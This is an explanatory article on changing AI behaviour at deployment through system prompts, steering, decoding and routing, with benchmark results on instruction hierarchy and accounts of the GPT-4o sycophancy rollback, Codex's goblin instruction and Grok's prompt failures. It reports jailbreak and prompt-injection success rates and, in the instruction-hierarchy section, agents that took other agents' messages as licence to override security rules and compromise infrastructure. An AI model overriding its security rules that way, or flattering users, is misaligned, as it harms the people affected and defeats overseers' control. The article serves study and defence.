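# Changing AI behaviour at deployment without changing the weights, and what that guarantees

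## What does it mean to change a model's behaviour without changing its weights?

Inference-time alignment, sometimes called test-time alignment, is a family of methods for changing how a trained AI model behaves while people are using it, without training it again. A developer can put instructions before the user's message, alter the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, forbid certain words, generate several answers and return the best, or pass the request to a different model. None of these methods changes the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine how the model turns input into output. A model whose weights no longer change is called frozen.

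Most people who use a language model use one that has been modified in this way. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) points out that developers rarely use an aligned model as it is. This matters for safety because developers test particular versions of a system. If a company adds an instruction or a filter after the tests, some of the results may no longer hold, and knowing that the weights are unchanged is not enough to tell which.

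### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For scale, *Kimi K3*, the model card for a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot, lists 2.8 trillion weights (about 104 billion of them active at a time), 93 layers and a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens.

The model turns each token of the text into a vector, which in Kimi K3 is a list of 7,168 numbers. Each layer takes these vectors, mixes in information from earlier tokens, and passes new vectors to the next layer. The vectors the layers compute are called activations. The weights are the same for every user's request, but the activations change with the text. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one.

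The software around the model then samples a token, meaning it draws one at random according to these probabilities. It appends the token to the text and runs the computation again for the next one. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the probability of the first token, multiplied by the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment-Aware Decoding*).

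Sampling settings also affect how a model answers. Temperature divides the token scores before the softmax, so a low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Moonshot tested Kimi K3 at temperature 1.0 throughout, with a top-p of 0.95 on single-step tasks and 1.0 (which drops nothing) on tasks where the model acts over many steps. So a single table of benchmark results can include results from the same weights sampled in two slightly different ways.

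### Five places to intervene

A developer can intervene first at the input by writing a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the user's messages and that every later computation depends on. While the layers are running, a developer with access to the model's internals can add a fixed direction, called a steering vector, to the activations. Once the model has produced its next-token probabilities, a decoding rule can raise some of them and set others to zero. In a method called best-of-N, the system generates several whole answers and returns the one scored highest by a reward model, a learned model whose scores serve as a proxy for the quality people want. Finally, the system can choose which model responds.

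Researchers classify these methods in different ways. *SDA* (2025) separates methods that rely on outside components from those that use the model's own capabilities. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) sorts them by whether they handle a token, a segment or a full answer at a time. Real systems often combine several of these methods.

However, all of these methods turn one policy into another. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible output or action in each situation. The frozen model alone defines a reference policy. Adding the prompt, steering, decoding rule, selection and filters produces the deployed policy, which is what users interact with. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment* treats a deployment-time method as a mathematical map from one policy to another.

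Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two products from the US company Anthropic, have the same weights but behave differently, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable 5 is for general use and runs with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and a few other subjects. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Mythos 5 runs without some of these safeguards and is available only to vetted partners. On tests of cybersecurity skills such as exploit development, Mythos 5 scores far higher than Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8 because Opus 4.8 answers those requests.

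Anthropic ran some safety tests on one of the two and some on the other, and labelled the results accordingly. In its launch announcement, it reported a low level of misaligned behaviour for Mythos 5 and concluded that Fable 5's would be similar because the underlying model is the same. That inference is sensible for the more than 95% of sessions in which no fallback occurs, but it still extends a result from one policy to another.

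### Why developers work this way

Speed is one reason. Anthropic's tests found that the new model had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company largely dealt with this by updating the system prompt of its claude.ai app, and left the repair in training for future releases. (A developer who reaches the same weights through the programming interface writes a different system prompt, so the repair belongs to the app and not to the model.)

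Changes of this sort are also easy to undo, so a test result from launch day can be out of date by the end of the week. At launch, Fable 5 had a further safeguard against requests for help with building frontier language models. According to the original text, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), the system would limit the model's effectiveness without telling the user, through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors or parameter-efficient fine-tuning. (Fine-tuning of that kind trains a small number of extra weights, so it is not strictly a frozen-model method.) Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that this would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected to the secrecy, and two days after the launch Willison linked to the company's apology and its promise to make the safeguard visible. The revised system card describes an ordinary fallback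 to an Opus model.

Leaving the weights unchanged can also avoid the cost of retraining. Lin and Zhang argue that retraining for every new failure is often impractical, and *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) presents deployment-time methods as a lightweight alternative or complement to expensive reinforcement learning that can adapt to changing objectives. But some of the computation moves to deployment. A system that returns one answer out of 64 has to generate all 64 for every question.

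Many developers have to change a model's behaviour without changing its weights because they cannot access them. The research group Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Developers who build on a closed model can still write prompts, compare finished answers and switch between models. Steering requires access to the activations, so developers usually have to run the model themselves to use it.

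### The tilted distribution

Much of the theory in this field concerns one particular deployed policy. Take the reference policy, multiply the probability of each answer by exp(w × reward), and divide by the total so that the probabilities again add up to one:

new probability = reference probability × exp(w × reward) ÷ Z

Z is the total, and w sets how strongly the reward counts. This is the tilted distribution, which equals the reference policy at w = 0.

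Suppose a model has only three possible answers to a question about a medicine. A careless answer has probability 0.90 and reward 0, a vague but harmless one has probability 0.09 and reward 1, and a careful, correct one has probability 0.01 and reward 3. At w = 1 the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 20.09, which gives 0.90, 0.245 and 0.201. These add up to about 1.35, and dividing by that total gives the new policy:

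| Answer | Reward | Reference policy | Tilted, w = 1 | Tilted, w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 0 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| Vague | 1 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Careful | 3 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.72 |

The careful answer is now fifteen times as likely as before, but the careless one is still the most probable of the three at w = 1. Berdoz and colleagues make the general point that even with a perfectly accurate reward, the tilted policy inherits the reference policy's biases, so a worse answer can remain more probable than a better one if its initial lead was large enough. Increasing w corrects this in the example, but it also makes the result depend more on the reward, which in practice comes from an imperfect model.

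Training can aim at this same distribution. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers commonly adjust the weights to maximize the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one (about 0.33 for the w = 1 column above). If the penalty has weight 1/w, the tilted distribution is the unique optimum. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a short proof, which rewrites the objective as (log Z)/w minus 1/w times the KL divergence between the chosen policy and the tilted one. The first term does not depend on the chosen policy, and the divergence is zero when the two policies coincide and positive otherwise. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is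 better viewed as Bayesian inference*, concluded that fine-tuning and decoding-time methods are two ways of approximating a target, and that choosing the target is a separate problem from reaching it. A system can therefore fail because the reward doesn't capture what people want or because the approximation is poor.

Approximation is unavoidable because nobody can compute Z for a real model. With a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens, there are more than 10^520 possible texts of a hundred tokens. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) analyses a method that draws N answers from the reference policy, then picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(w × reward). As N grows, the result approaches the tilted distribution. The problem is harder for methods that tilt one token at a time. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via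 Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the correct next-token probabilities would require a sum over every possible continuation, so these methods use a heuristic instead.

However good the approximation is, reweighting cannot produce an answer to which the reference policy gives zero probability, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero. An answer that the policy almost never gives will also rarely appear among N samples. Lin and Zhang count this among the main weaknesses of search-based methods, since selection alone cannot recover good answers that are rare in the model's own distribution.

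### How much assurance a method gives

Tilting cannot remove an answer either, because exp(w × reward) is always above zero. If the careless answer's reward in the example changes from 0 to −10, at w = 1, its probability falls from 0.90 to roughly 1 in 11,000. If a million people ask the question, about ninety will still get the careless answer.

A hard guarantee, one that holds for every output by construction, needs a different operation. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never produce a curse word. The target policy gives every answer containing such a word a probability of exactly zero and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. A program can implement this by checking each finished answer, discarding it if it contains a listed word, and sampling another. The guarantee holds against every user, including hostile ones, because no prompt can change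 what the program does with a listed word. But it covers only the words on the list, so a misspelt curse or a cruel remark in polite language would pass. It also assumes that the check has no bugs and that every answer goes through it.

Most of what people want from a safe system can't be specified as a list of strings. For these goals, the best available proof is often a statistical guarantee, which is a proved bound on the probability of failure under stated assumptions. Chittepu and colleagues rely on such a proof. They subtract a penalty proportional to a learned harm score from the reward, and use a small sample of calibration prompts to set the size of the penalty so that the average harm score should stay within a budget. Their theorem concerns how well a finite sample can estimate the right penalty. It assumes that the scores are bounded and that the calibration prompts are independent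 draws from the prompts the system will face, and they warn that calibration may be sensitive to a mismatch between the two sets of prompts. An attacker who chooses prompts deliberately breaks the assumption about prompts. Even where the assumptions hold, the budget applies to an average, so many harmless answers can offset a few very harmful ones, and the harm score is itself a model's estimate. The link between penalty and budget is exact only for methods that sample whole answers.

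Everything else has to be measured by testing the model's behaviour, and such tests make up most of the published evidence. Lin and Zhang attacked an 8-billion-weight Llama model with harmful requests, supplying the opening words of the model's own reply. The attack succeeded 54.0% of the time against the plain model and 34.3% of the time when the system returned the best of 64 answers, as scored by a reward model. That is a real improvement, but it was measured on one model, with one reward model, one set of requests and one kind of attack. An attacker who studies the defence and adapts to it may do better.

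More testing makes such evidence stronger but doesn't change what kind of evidence it is. Anthropic's bug bounty on Fable 5's classifiers found no universal jailbreak, a general-purpose technique for getting past the safeguards, in over 1,000 hours of testing. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic thinks that preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them at scale.

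Measurements depend on who is using the model, even when nobody is attacking it. Anthropic's early data showed fallbacks to Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions. When Moonshot ran Fable 5 on the coding benchmark SWE-Marathon, fallbacks occurred on 35% of the tasks. Sessions and benchmark tasks are different units, but the mix of requests probably accounts for much of the gap.

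## How reliably does a system prompt control a model?

The software around the model joins the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions, with the user's messages and any earlier replies into one sequence of text, with special markers where each speaker's turn begins. Nothing in the model's computation checks the answer against the system prompt. Because the softmax gives every token some probability, no wording of a prompt can reduce a forbidden word's probability to exactly zero.

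The system prompt gets its authority from training. Developers train models on conversations in which instructions from different sources conflict, and reward answers that follow the more trusted source. Researchers call this ranking of sources the instruction hierarchy. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea to Wallace and colleagues, who proposed in 2024 that system messages should outrank user messages, and that both should outrank the output of tools such as search engines. OpenAI now trains its models on four levels: system, developer, user and tool. In this scheme, the system message comes from OpenAI and the developer message from a company building on the model, though most benchmarks treat the two as one.

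Guo and colleagues define precisely what a perfectly obedient model would do. It would start with the set of all possible responses and keep only those that the highest-ranking source permits. It would then go down the ranking, narrowing the set each time but skipping any instruction that would leave the set empty. If the system prompt requires JSON, a structured data format, then a user's request for a short answer narrows the set further, but a request for plain prose has no effect because it would empty the set. Training makes a real model behave to some degree as if it followed these steps, but no program carries them out when the model answers.

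Some researchers have tried to build the ranking deeper into the model by adding a priority signal to the vectors it computes. But the model still has to learn how to use that signal during training.

Models differ greatly in how well they have learned to rank the system prompt above the user's message. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible rules, such as answering in JSON and answering in plain prose. Every model followed the rules at least 94% of the time when given only one of the pair. When one rule was in the system prompt and the other was in the user's message, the share of answers that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% (Llama-3.1-8B) to 96%.

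A high score on this test could mean that a model favours one position in the text, so Balp-Straffon and colleagues also put both rules in the user's message and compared the results. For Gemma-4-31B, compliance was 45 percentage points higher when the rule came from the system prompt. For three models it was lower (by 29 points for Llama-3.1-8B), and for two it was about the same. One of those two, Gemma-3-27B, has no separate system role. Its template pastes the system prompt into the user's turn, so putting instructions in the "system" field gives them no extra authority.

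Even where the markers exist, models may give them little weight. *Control Illusion* (2025) tested six leading models of the time and reports that they followed instructions backed by appeals to authority, expertise or consensus more reliably than instructions backed by the system role. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports that a model's internal representation of who is speaking depends more on writing style than on the markers around the text.

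### Compliance in single exchanges

Tests with small open models and formatting rules are weak evidence about the best systems. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 configurations of models from several companies, running every scenario five times. In 499 scenarios, the user asks for something that the system prompt forbids. In another 1,824, text returned by a tool, such as an email or a web page, contains an unauthorized instruction. The scenarios range from banning a word to simulating agents that write code or handle support tickets.

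On average, the models kept to the system prompt in 84.6% of conflicts with the user, and to the user's task in 69.6% of conflicts with tool output. In control scenarios without a conflict they passed 96.6% and 98.3% of the time, so most of the failures come from the conflict and not from the difficulty of the task. The averages hide a wide spread:

| Model | System prompt over user (%) | User over tool output (%) |
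|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, medium reasoning | 98.3 | 97.2 |
| GPT 5.4, no reasoning | 94.0 | 81.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | 95.6 | 93.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B, no reasoning | 92.3 | 77.7 |
| Grok 4.20, with reasoning | 92.7 | 61.2 |
| Grok 4.20, no reasoning | 71.7 | 53.2 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4 | 5.4 |

Reasoning here means the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. It helps in all three pairs, so an operator who turns it off to save money also weakens the system prompt's control over the model. The newest models may do better than any of these. GPT 5.6, for example, was not tested and was used only to judge other models' answers.

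Compliance also depends on what the rule is about. Averaged over all 32 configurations, models stayed within a permitted topic 97.1% of the time. They obeyed a ban on one specific tool 89.5% of the time, but a ban on all tools only 53.2% of the time. A developer would use a ban on all tools to keep an agent from taking any action. GPT 5.4 with medium reasoning had a perfect score on the category that includes these bans, so the weakness isn't universal.

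The wording of the system prompt also affects compliance. When McCauley and colleagues added clauses telling the model to ignore attempts to override the rule, average compliance on a matched set of direct requests rose from 78.3% to 93.2%. When they also prescribed the exact refusal to give, compliance fell to 85.0%. To pass at that level, a model had to both obey the rule and give the refusal, so the drop may not mean that models broke the original rule more often. Models followed the rule slightly less often when requests were indirect, such as a user asking for "a couple of examples" without mentioning that the system prompt bans the word "example". With reasoning on, Grok 4.20's compliance fell from 96.3% on direct requests to 86.3% on indirect ones.

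The benchmark uses fixed requests and a single user turn, so it doesn't measure how reliably a model follows its system prompt when someone keeps trying new ways to get around it. Its mix of rules also doesn't match that of any real product.

### Where the failure occurs

The remedy for a wrong answer depends on how the model reached it. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) divide following instructions into three stages: identifying the relevant instructions, resolving any conflict between them according to their rank, and carrying out the decision. They tested models that expose their reasoning on conflicts with a known right answer, then used a language model to find the first stage at which each failed attempt went wrong. They acknowledge that the written reasoning is evidence of what the model computed but not an infallible record of it.

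The three models diagnosed failed in different ways. On rules about form, such as word counts and required words, Qwen3.6-35B mostly resolved conflicts wrongly when the two instructions were close together, and mostly missed the system instruction when they were far apart. On safety tasks, such as keeping an access code secret, it usually found both instructions but followed the wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly failed at the last stage, which is writing an answer that follows the instruction it has correctly chosen. In one case, the system prompt contained a secret code and said that no answer might include it, and the user asked for pseudocode describing the system instructions. The model wrote in its reasoning that the code must not appear, but then included it in the pseudocode.

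AI agents' mistakes about which instructions take priority have already contributed to a serious incident. In 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the agents took messages from other agents as permission to override the security rules in their system messages.

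Chen and colleagues also tested conflicts between two whole tasks, which earlier training sets had left out. They wrote 99 text-processing instructions and paired them so that each tells the model to transform the message containing the other. For example, the system prompt might say to wrap the user's message in tags, while the user's message says to swap upper and lower case throughout the system prompt. The correct response is to wrap the user's instruction in tags without following it. Before extra training, six models gave exactly the required answer in 9.7% to 55.0% of 9,544 cases.

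Most of those failures are mistakes in carrying out the right task rather than disobedience. Some of the transformations involve ciphers or rearranging every character, and one wrong character counts as a failure. Qwen3.6-27B had the lowest score, but in 97.5% of its failures it stated the right task and then did it incorrectly. By contrast, Gemma4-12B gave the required answer 42.3% of the time and an answer matching neither task in about 34% of cases, which implies that it carried out the user's task perfectly in the remaining 23% or so. The much larger Kimi K3 matched neither task in about 17% of cases, nearly always because it made mistakes in carrying out the right one.

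Clearer wording may help a model that picks the wrong task, but it will do little for one that can't do the right task accurately, so a developer choosing a remedy needs to know which problem the model has. Both problems reveal the access code, so the system prompt fails as a safeguard in either case.

### Long conversations and long lists of rules

Most system prompts have to work for more than one exchange, but a model can stop following them as a conversation gets longer. Kariyappa and Suh gave Gemma-4-31B a system prompt of about ten lines, one of which was "Only respond in English". They inserted some harmless conversation, then had the user ask for the previous answer in French. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time after one inserted exchange, and never after eight. Yet when they asked the same model, over the same conversation, whether the user's request conflicted with a higher-ranking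 instruction, it answered correctly almost every time. This suggests that the model stopped applying the rule even though it still had access to it.

Models follow a rule more reliably over a long conversation when nobody challenges it. The *SEQUOR* benchmark (2026) tests whether models keep following a user's stated constraints in conversations of up to 50 turns. Accuracy falls steadily even with a single constraint given at the start, but by at most 12% in that condition and two others. Models do worse when constraints accumulate over the conversation than when they are all given at once, and accuracy recovers when the constraints are reset. The contrast with the English-only test suggests that distance from an instruction reduces compliance most when a newer instruction conflicts with it, although the two tests use different rules and models.

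*Prompt Governance* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviews 287 papers that make claims about what system prompts and similar instructions can do. It cites studies in which models forget instructions in long contexts, behave less consistently as the number of guidelines grows, or give different results when the same instructions appear in a different order. The last effect is a problem for developers, who may reorder a list of rules without expecting the model's behaviour to change. However, the review also cites studies in which explicit priorities or layered instructions kept behaviour consistent, in some cases over long interactions. It describes the literature as fragmented and contradictory, which is fair, since each result applies to particular models, rules and prompts.

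### Adding checks without retraining

Models can often recognize a conflict between instructions that they go on to handle badly, so a system can ask them to check for conflicts in a separate step. Kariyappa and Suh tried two ways of doing this without changing the weights. In one, a second copy of the model checks the conversation for conflicts while the first is answering. If it finds one, the system discards the answer and starts again with a warning added. In the other, the model reviews its finished draft and rewrites it if the draft breaks a higher-ranking instruction.

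The review of drafts reduced failures on rules about form by 81% to 99% across three models. A fixed reminder to follow the hierarchy, placed after the user's message, had already reduced them sharply. Failures on safety tasks were harder to reduce for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The reminder could make its results worse, and the review often accepted refusals that quoted the phrase they were meant to protect. On those tasks, the reviewing model also reported conflicts in 20.8% of harmless requests, and a second model judged these reports unnecessary. The better of the two checks reduced successful attacks on GPT-5.3 by 45% against an attacker program that revised its messages after each attempt.

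On requests with no conflict, the parallel check increased the median response time by 17% and the review of drafts increased it by 48%. Both checks also rely on a prompted model to enforce a prompt, so they have their own error rates.

*Hierarchical Alignment* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits the conversation into separate instructions and uses a small language model to look for pairs that contradict each other. A constraint solver, an ordinary program that finds the best combination satisfying a set of logical conditions, then selects which instructions to keep, always preferring higher-ranking ones. The main model receives the selected instructions along with notices about the rejected ones. The solver's selection is guaranteed to respect the ranking, but only for the conflicts that the small model found, and the main model may still fail to follow the selected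 instructions.

### What training adds

Developers can train models to obey system prompts better. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini with reinforcement learning against a second model that wrote messages meant to make it break a higher-ranking rule. The attacking model tried each message on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised it using the result. Short programs graded the answers, for instance by checking whether a secret PIN appeared, so the model could not score well by misleading a judge. To keep the model from learning to refuse everything, some tasks were harmless requests that looked forbidden, and refusing them counted as a failure.

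After training, the model's average compliance over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its compliance against human testers who adapted their attacks to it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, and unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7% on a safety evaluation with a policy in the system prompt. When system and user instructions conflicted, the model obeyed the system 95% of the time, up from 84%, but when system and developer instructions conflicted, the rate stayed at 86%. The model also won slightly fewer comparisons of chat quality against an older model.

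Chen and colleagues trained two small models on their competing text-processing tasks and tested them on unrelated benchmarks. Performance with conflicting instructions, as a percentage of performance without conflict, rose by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B. Such a broad gain from artificial exercises suggests that the models learned something general about which instructions take priority. However, the tests did not include attackers who adapt to the trained models. In a few cases, a model also did better with a conflict than without one, which is a sign of overcorrection.

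These improvements come from changing the weights, so they don't help a developer who has only the original GPT-5-Mini. Someone writing a system prompt for a frozen model has to rely on the ranking of instructions the model has already learned, and the same prompt can have very different effects on different models. In tests by McCauley and colleagues, Grok 4.20 with reasoning and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite resisted instructions hidden in tool output at nearly the same rate, 31.0% and 31.6%, when the system prompt didn't warn about them. With a detailed warning, Grok's rate rose to 88.9% and Nova's to 35.2%.

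A compliance figure therefore describes a prompt and a model together, and replacing either calls for a new test. (Whether any prompt could guarantee compliance, even in theory, is a separate question.)

Regulators have started to treat the text of a system prompt as evidence of how a system behaves. A US executive order of July 2025 lets companies selling language models to the federal government disclose the system prompt as a way to show ideological neutrality. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks providers to give evaluators a specification that includes the system prompt. Neumann and colleagues, who examined both policies, warn that such rules can create a "false sense of control" if officials read the instructions but don't test what the model does with them. The European approach is better in this respect, because the prompt goes to people who are also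 testing the model. But the code doesn't require providers to log changes to the prompt or repeat the evaluation after a change, so the prompt in use may no longer be the one the evaluators read.

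## What happened when companies changed live models through prompts?

A new system prompt takes effect as soon as the software starts sending it to the model, so companies use prompts for emergency fixes when a trained model misbehaves in public. But a bad instruction can take effect just as fast. Several companies have published accounts of both kinds of change.

### A temporary repair for GPT-4o

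On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a newly trained version of its GPT-4o model. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025).

The cause was in the weights. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had made several changes to training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The model did well on the usual tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model.

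The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Restoring an old model is a choice between policies, a different method from prompting. MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025) reported that free users got the old version back before paying users.

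Willison (2025) recorded that the new prompt told the model to be direct and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that this wording was a stopgap, and that the problem hadn't come from a phrase in the previous prompt about matching the user's vibe, even though that phrase looked like an obvious cause. Reading a prompt for suspicious lines is a poor way to diagnose a fault that may lie in the weights.

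OpenAI says the new prompt reduced much of the harm, but its account gives no figures for how sycophantic the model was before and after the change. The company replaced the weights anyway, which suggests that it didn't think the prompt was enough. It could do so within a day because it still had an earlier version that behaved better.

### Goblins in Codex

A year later, OpenAI employees testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company's coding agent, noticed that the model kept mentioning goblins and similar creatures in its metaphors. OpenAI had no corrected version to replace it with.

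OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. This personality had its own system prompt, and OpenAI had also trained its models to adopt the personality, using a reward for playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins over other answers to the same problems. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses.

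The other third of the mentions came from responses outside the Nerdy personality. Rewarding the behaviour under one system prompt did not confine it to that prompt. As mentions of goblins became more common during training with the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. OpenAI thinks the habit spread further when the company reused its models' answers as training examples.

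OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training, so the company also changed the prompt that Codex sends, adding an instruction not to talk about the creatures. Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'* (2026) lists the forbidden creatures as goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Anyone could read the instruction, because OpenAI had published Codex's files on the code-sharing site GitHub.

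Users could also remove the instruction, because Codex keeps a copy of its instructions on the user's computer. OpenAI published a command that starts the program without the lines about goblins. Little is at stake if a coding assistant talks about goblins, but a safety instruction stored in the same place would be just as easy to delete.

OpenAI's account doesn't measure how well the instruction works. In an informal test posted on the forum LessWrong, *Goblin mode 24 hours later* (2026), the tester had trouble triggering the habit. Asked ten times what it would want to discuss in a conversation about fantasy and adventure, GPT-5.5 never mentioned goblins, with or without the Codex prompt. But when asked for a one-word verdict on whether goblins are good or bad, it answered "bad" all ten times without the prompt and "good" all ten times with it. A prompt written for a coding agent had reversed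 the model's answer to a question unrelated to coding, though the test doesn't show which line was responsible because the tester added the whole prompt.

### Instructions that made Grok misbehave

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on the social network X. In May 2025 it began inserting false claims about hate crimes against white South Africans into unrelated conversations. It appeared normal again the next day. xAI said an employee had bypassed its code review to make an unauthorized change.

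xAI did not disclose exactly what the employee had changed, according to *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* (2025), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Grok's replies to users described a system prompt that required it to treat the claims as real, but a model's descriptions of its own instructions aren't reliable evidence. xAI's remedies do suggest that the employee changed the prompt, because the company promised to stop employees from editing it without authorization and to publish it on GitHub. In a similar incident in February, an engineer instructed Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Users of X noticed the problem before the company did in both cases.

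Grok failed again in July, for a different reason. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on the 7th, xAI updated code that runs before the bot, and the update unexpectedly added a set of discarded instructions. Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The instructions were live for 16 hours before xAI switched the bot off, according to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

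xAI found the lines responsible by running ablations, removing parts of the instructions and checking how the behaviour changed. The three lines it identified were instructions to be unafraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the post engaging. None of them mentions Jews or Hitler. xAI concluded that they led Grok to put engaging the user above its "core values" and to reinforce whatever was already in the thread, including hate speech. A reviewer who read these lines, or tried them on friendly posts, could easily have missed the danger.

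xAI called the update "independent of the underlying language model", a phrase quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts* (2025). That is a fair description of the cause, since the weights hadn't changed. However, the weights determined what Grok did with those three lines, and a model trained to refuse hateful requests more firmly might have followed them without repeating the hatred.

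xAI had also made a separate and public change to Grok's prompt a few days earlier. Over the 4 July weekend it told the bot not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported. Some users were already complaining that Grok had moved to the right, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, quoted a programmer who blamed the new prompt. With two changes so close together, outsiders can't easily check xAI's explanation that the discarded instructions were at fault.

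The promises xAI made in May didn't prevent the July error. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), US lawmakers asked which of the promised checks xAI had put in place. Even a strict review of prompt edits might have missed the error, because it entered through other code. Publishing the prompt has a similar weakness, since it helps outsiders only if the published text matches what the software sends to the model.

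### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

In the same month, users noticed that xAI's new model, Grok 4, often searched X for Musk's posts before giving its opinion on subjects such as abortion or the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The system prompt contained no instruction to do this. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports Willison's explanation that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI. xAI similarly said that when asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then looked up what the company or Musk had said.

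By 13 July, xAI had added a note to the prompt saying that this was not the policy it wanted and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". On 15 July it announced a more direct instruction to base answers on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. xAI published the wording but didn't say in its statement how often Grok 4 still consulted Musk's posts afterwards.

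A second repair dealt with the aftermath of the "MechaHitler" posts. Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found a viral meme about those posts. Deleting the earlier instructions had stopped the bot from writing more of them, but the old ones were still all over the web, where the newer model found them. xAI told Grok 4 to distrust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching in such cases. The company later added the words "even when asked" (Willison, 2025), presumably because the first version did not cover every case.

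### Speed, completeness and reversal

| Case | How quickly the company acted | What the prompt change left in place | Who could undo the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | New prompt about two days after the release was complete | Sycophantic weights, until OpenAI replaced them | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | Instruction added after internal testing | The habit in the weights | OpenAI, or any Codex user |
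| Grok, May 2025 | Apparently normal by the next day | Replies already posted | xAI |
| Grok, July 2025 | Bot switched off after 16 hours | Posts and memes on the web | xAI |
| Grok 4 | New prompt within days | The tendency in the weights, until a later fix | xAI |

Noticing and diagnosing a problem seems to have taken longer than editing the prompt. OpenAI spent two days watching how people used the new GPT-4o before it edited the prompt, and xAI had to run experiments to find three bad lines. Better monitoring would probably speed up repairs more than faster prompt editing would.

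How complete a repair is depends on what caused the fault. If the prompt caused it, removing the bad text restores the earlier policy for all new answers. If training caused it, a new instruction makes the behaviour less common, but the weights still favour it, and the repair lasts only as long as the instruction reaches the model and the model follows it. The software error in the July incident brought back discarded instructions. Such an error could also drop a safety instruction, and the model would then behave as it did before the repair.

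The ability to undo a change easily is useful only if the right people have it. In May 2025, one xAI employee altered a public chatbot without approval.

### Side effects

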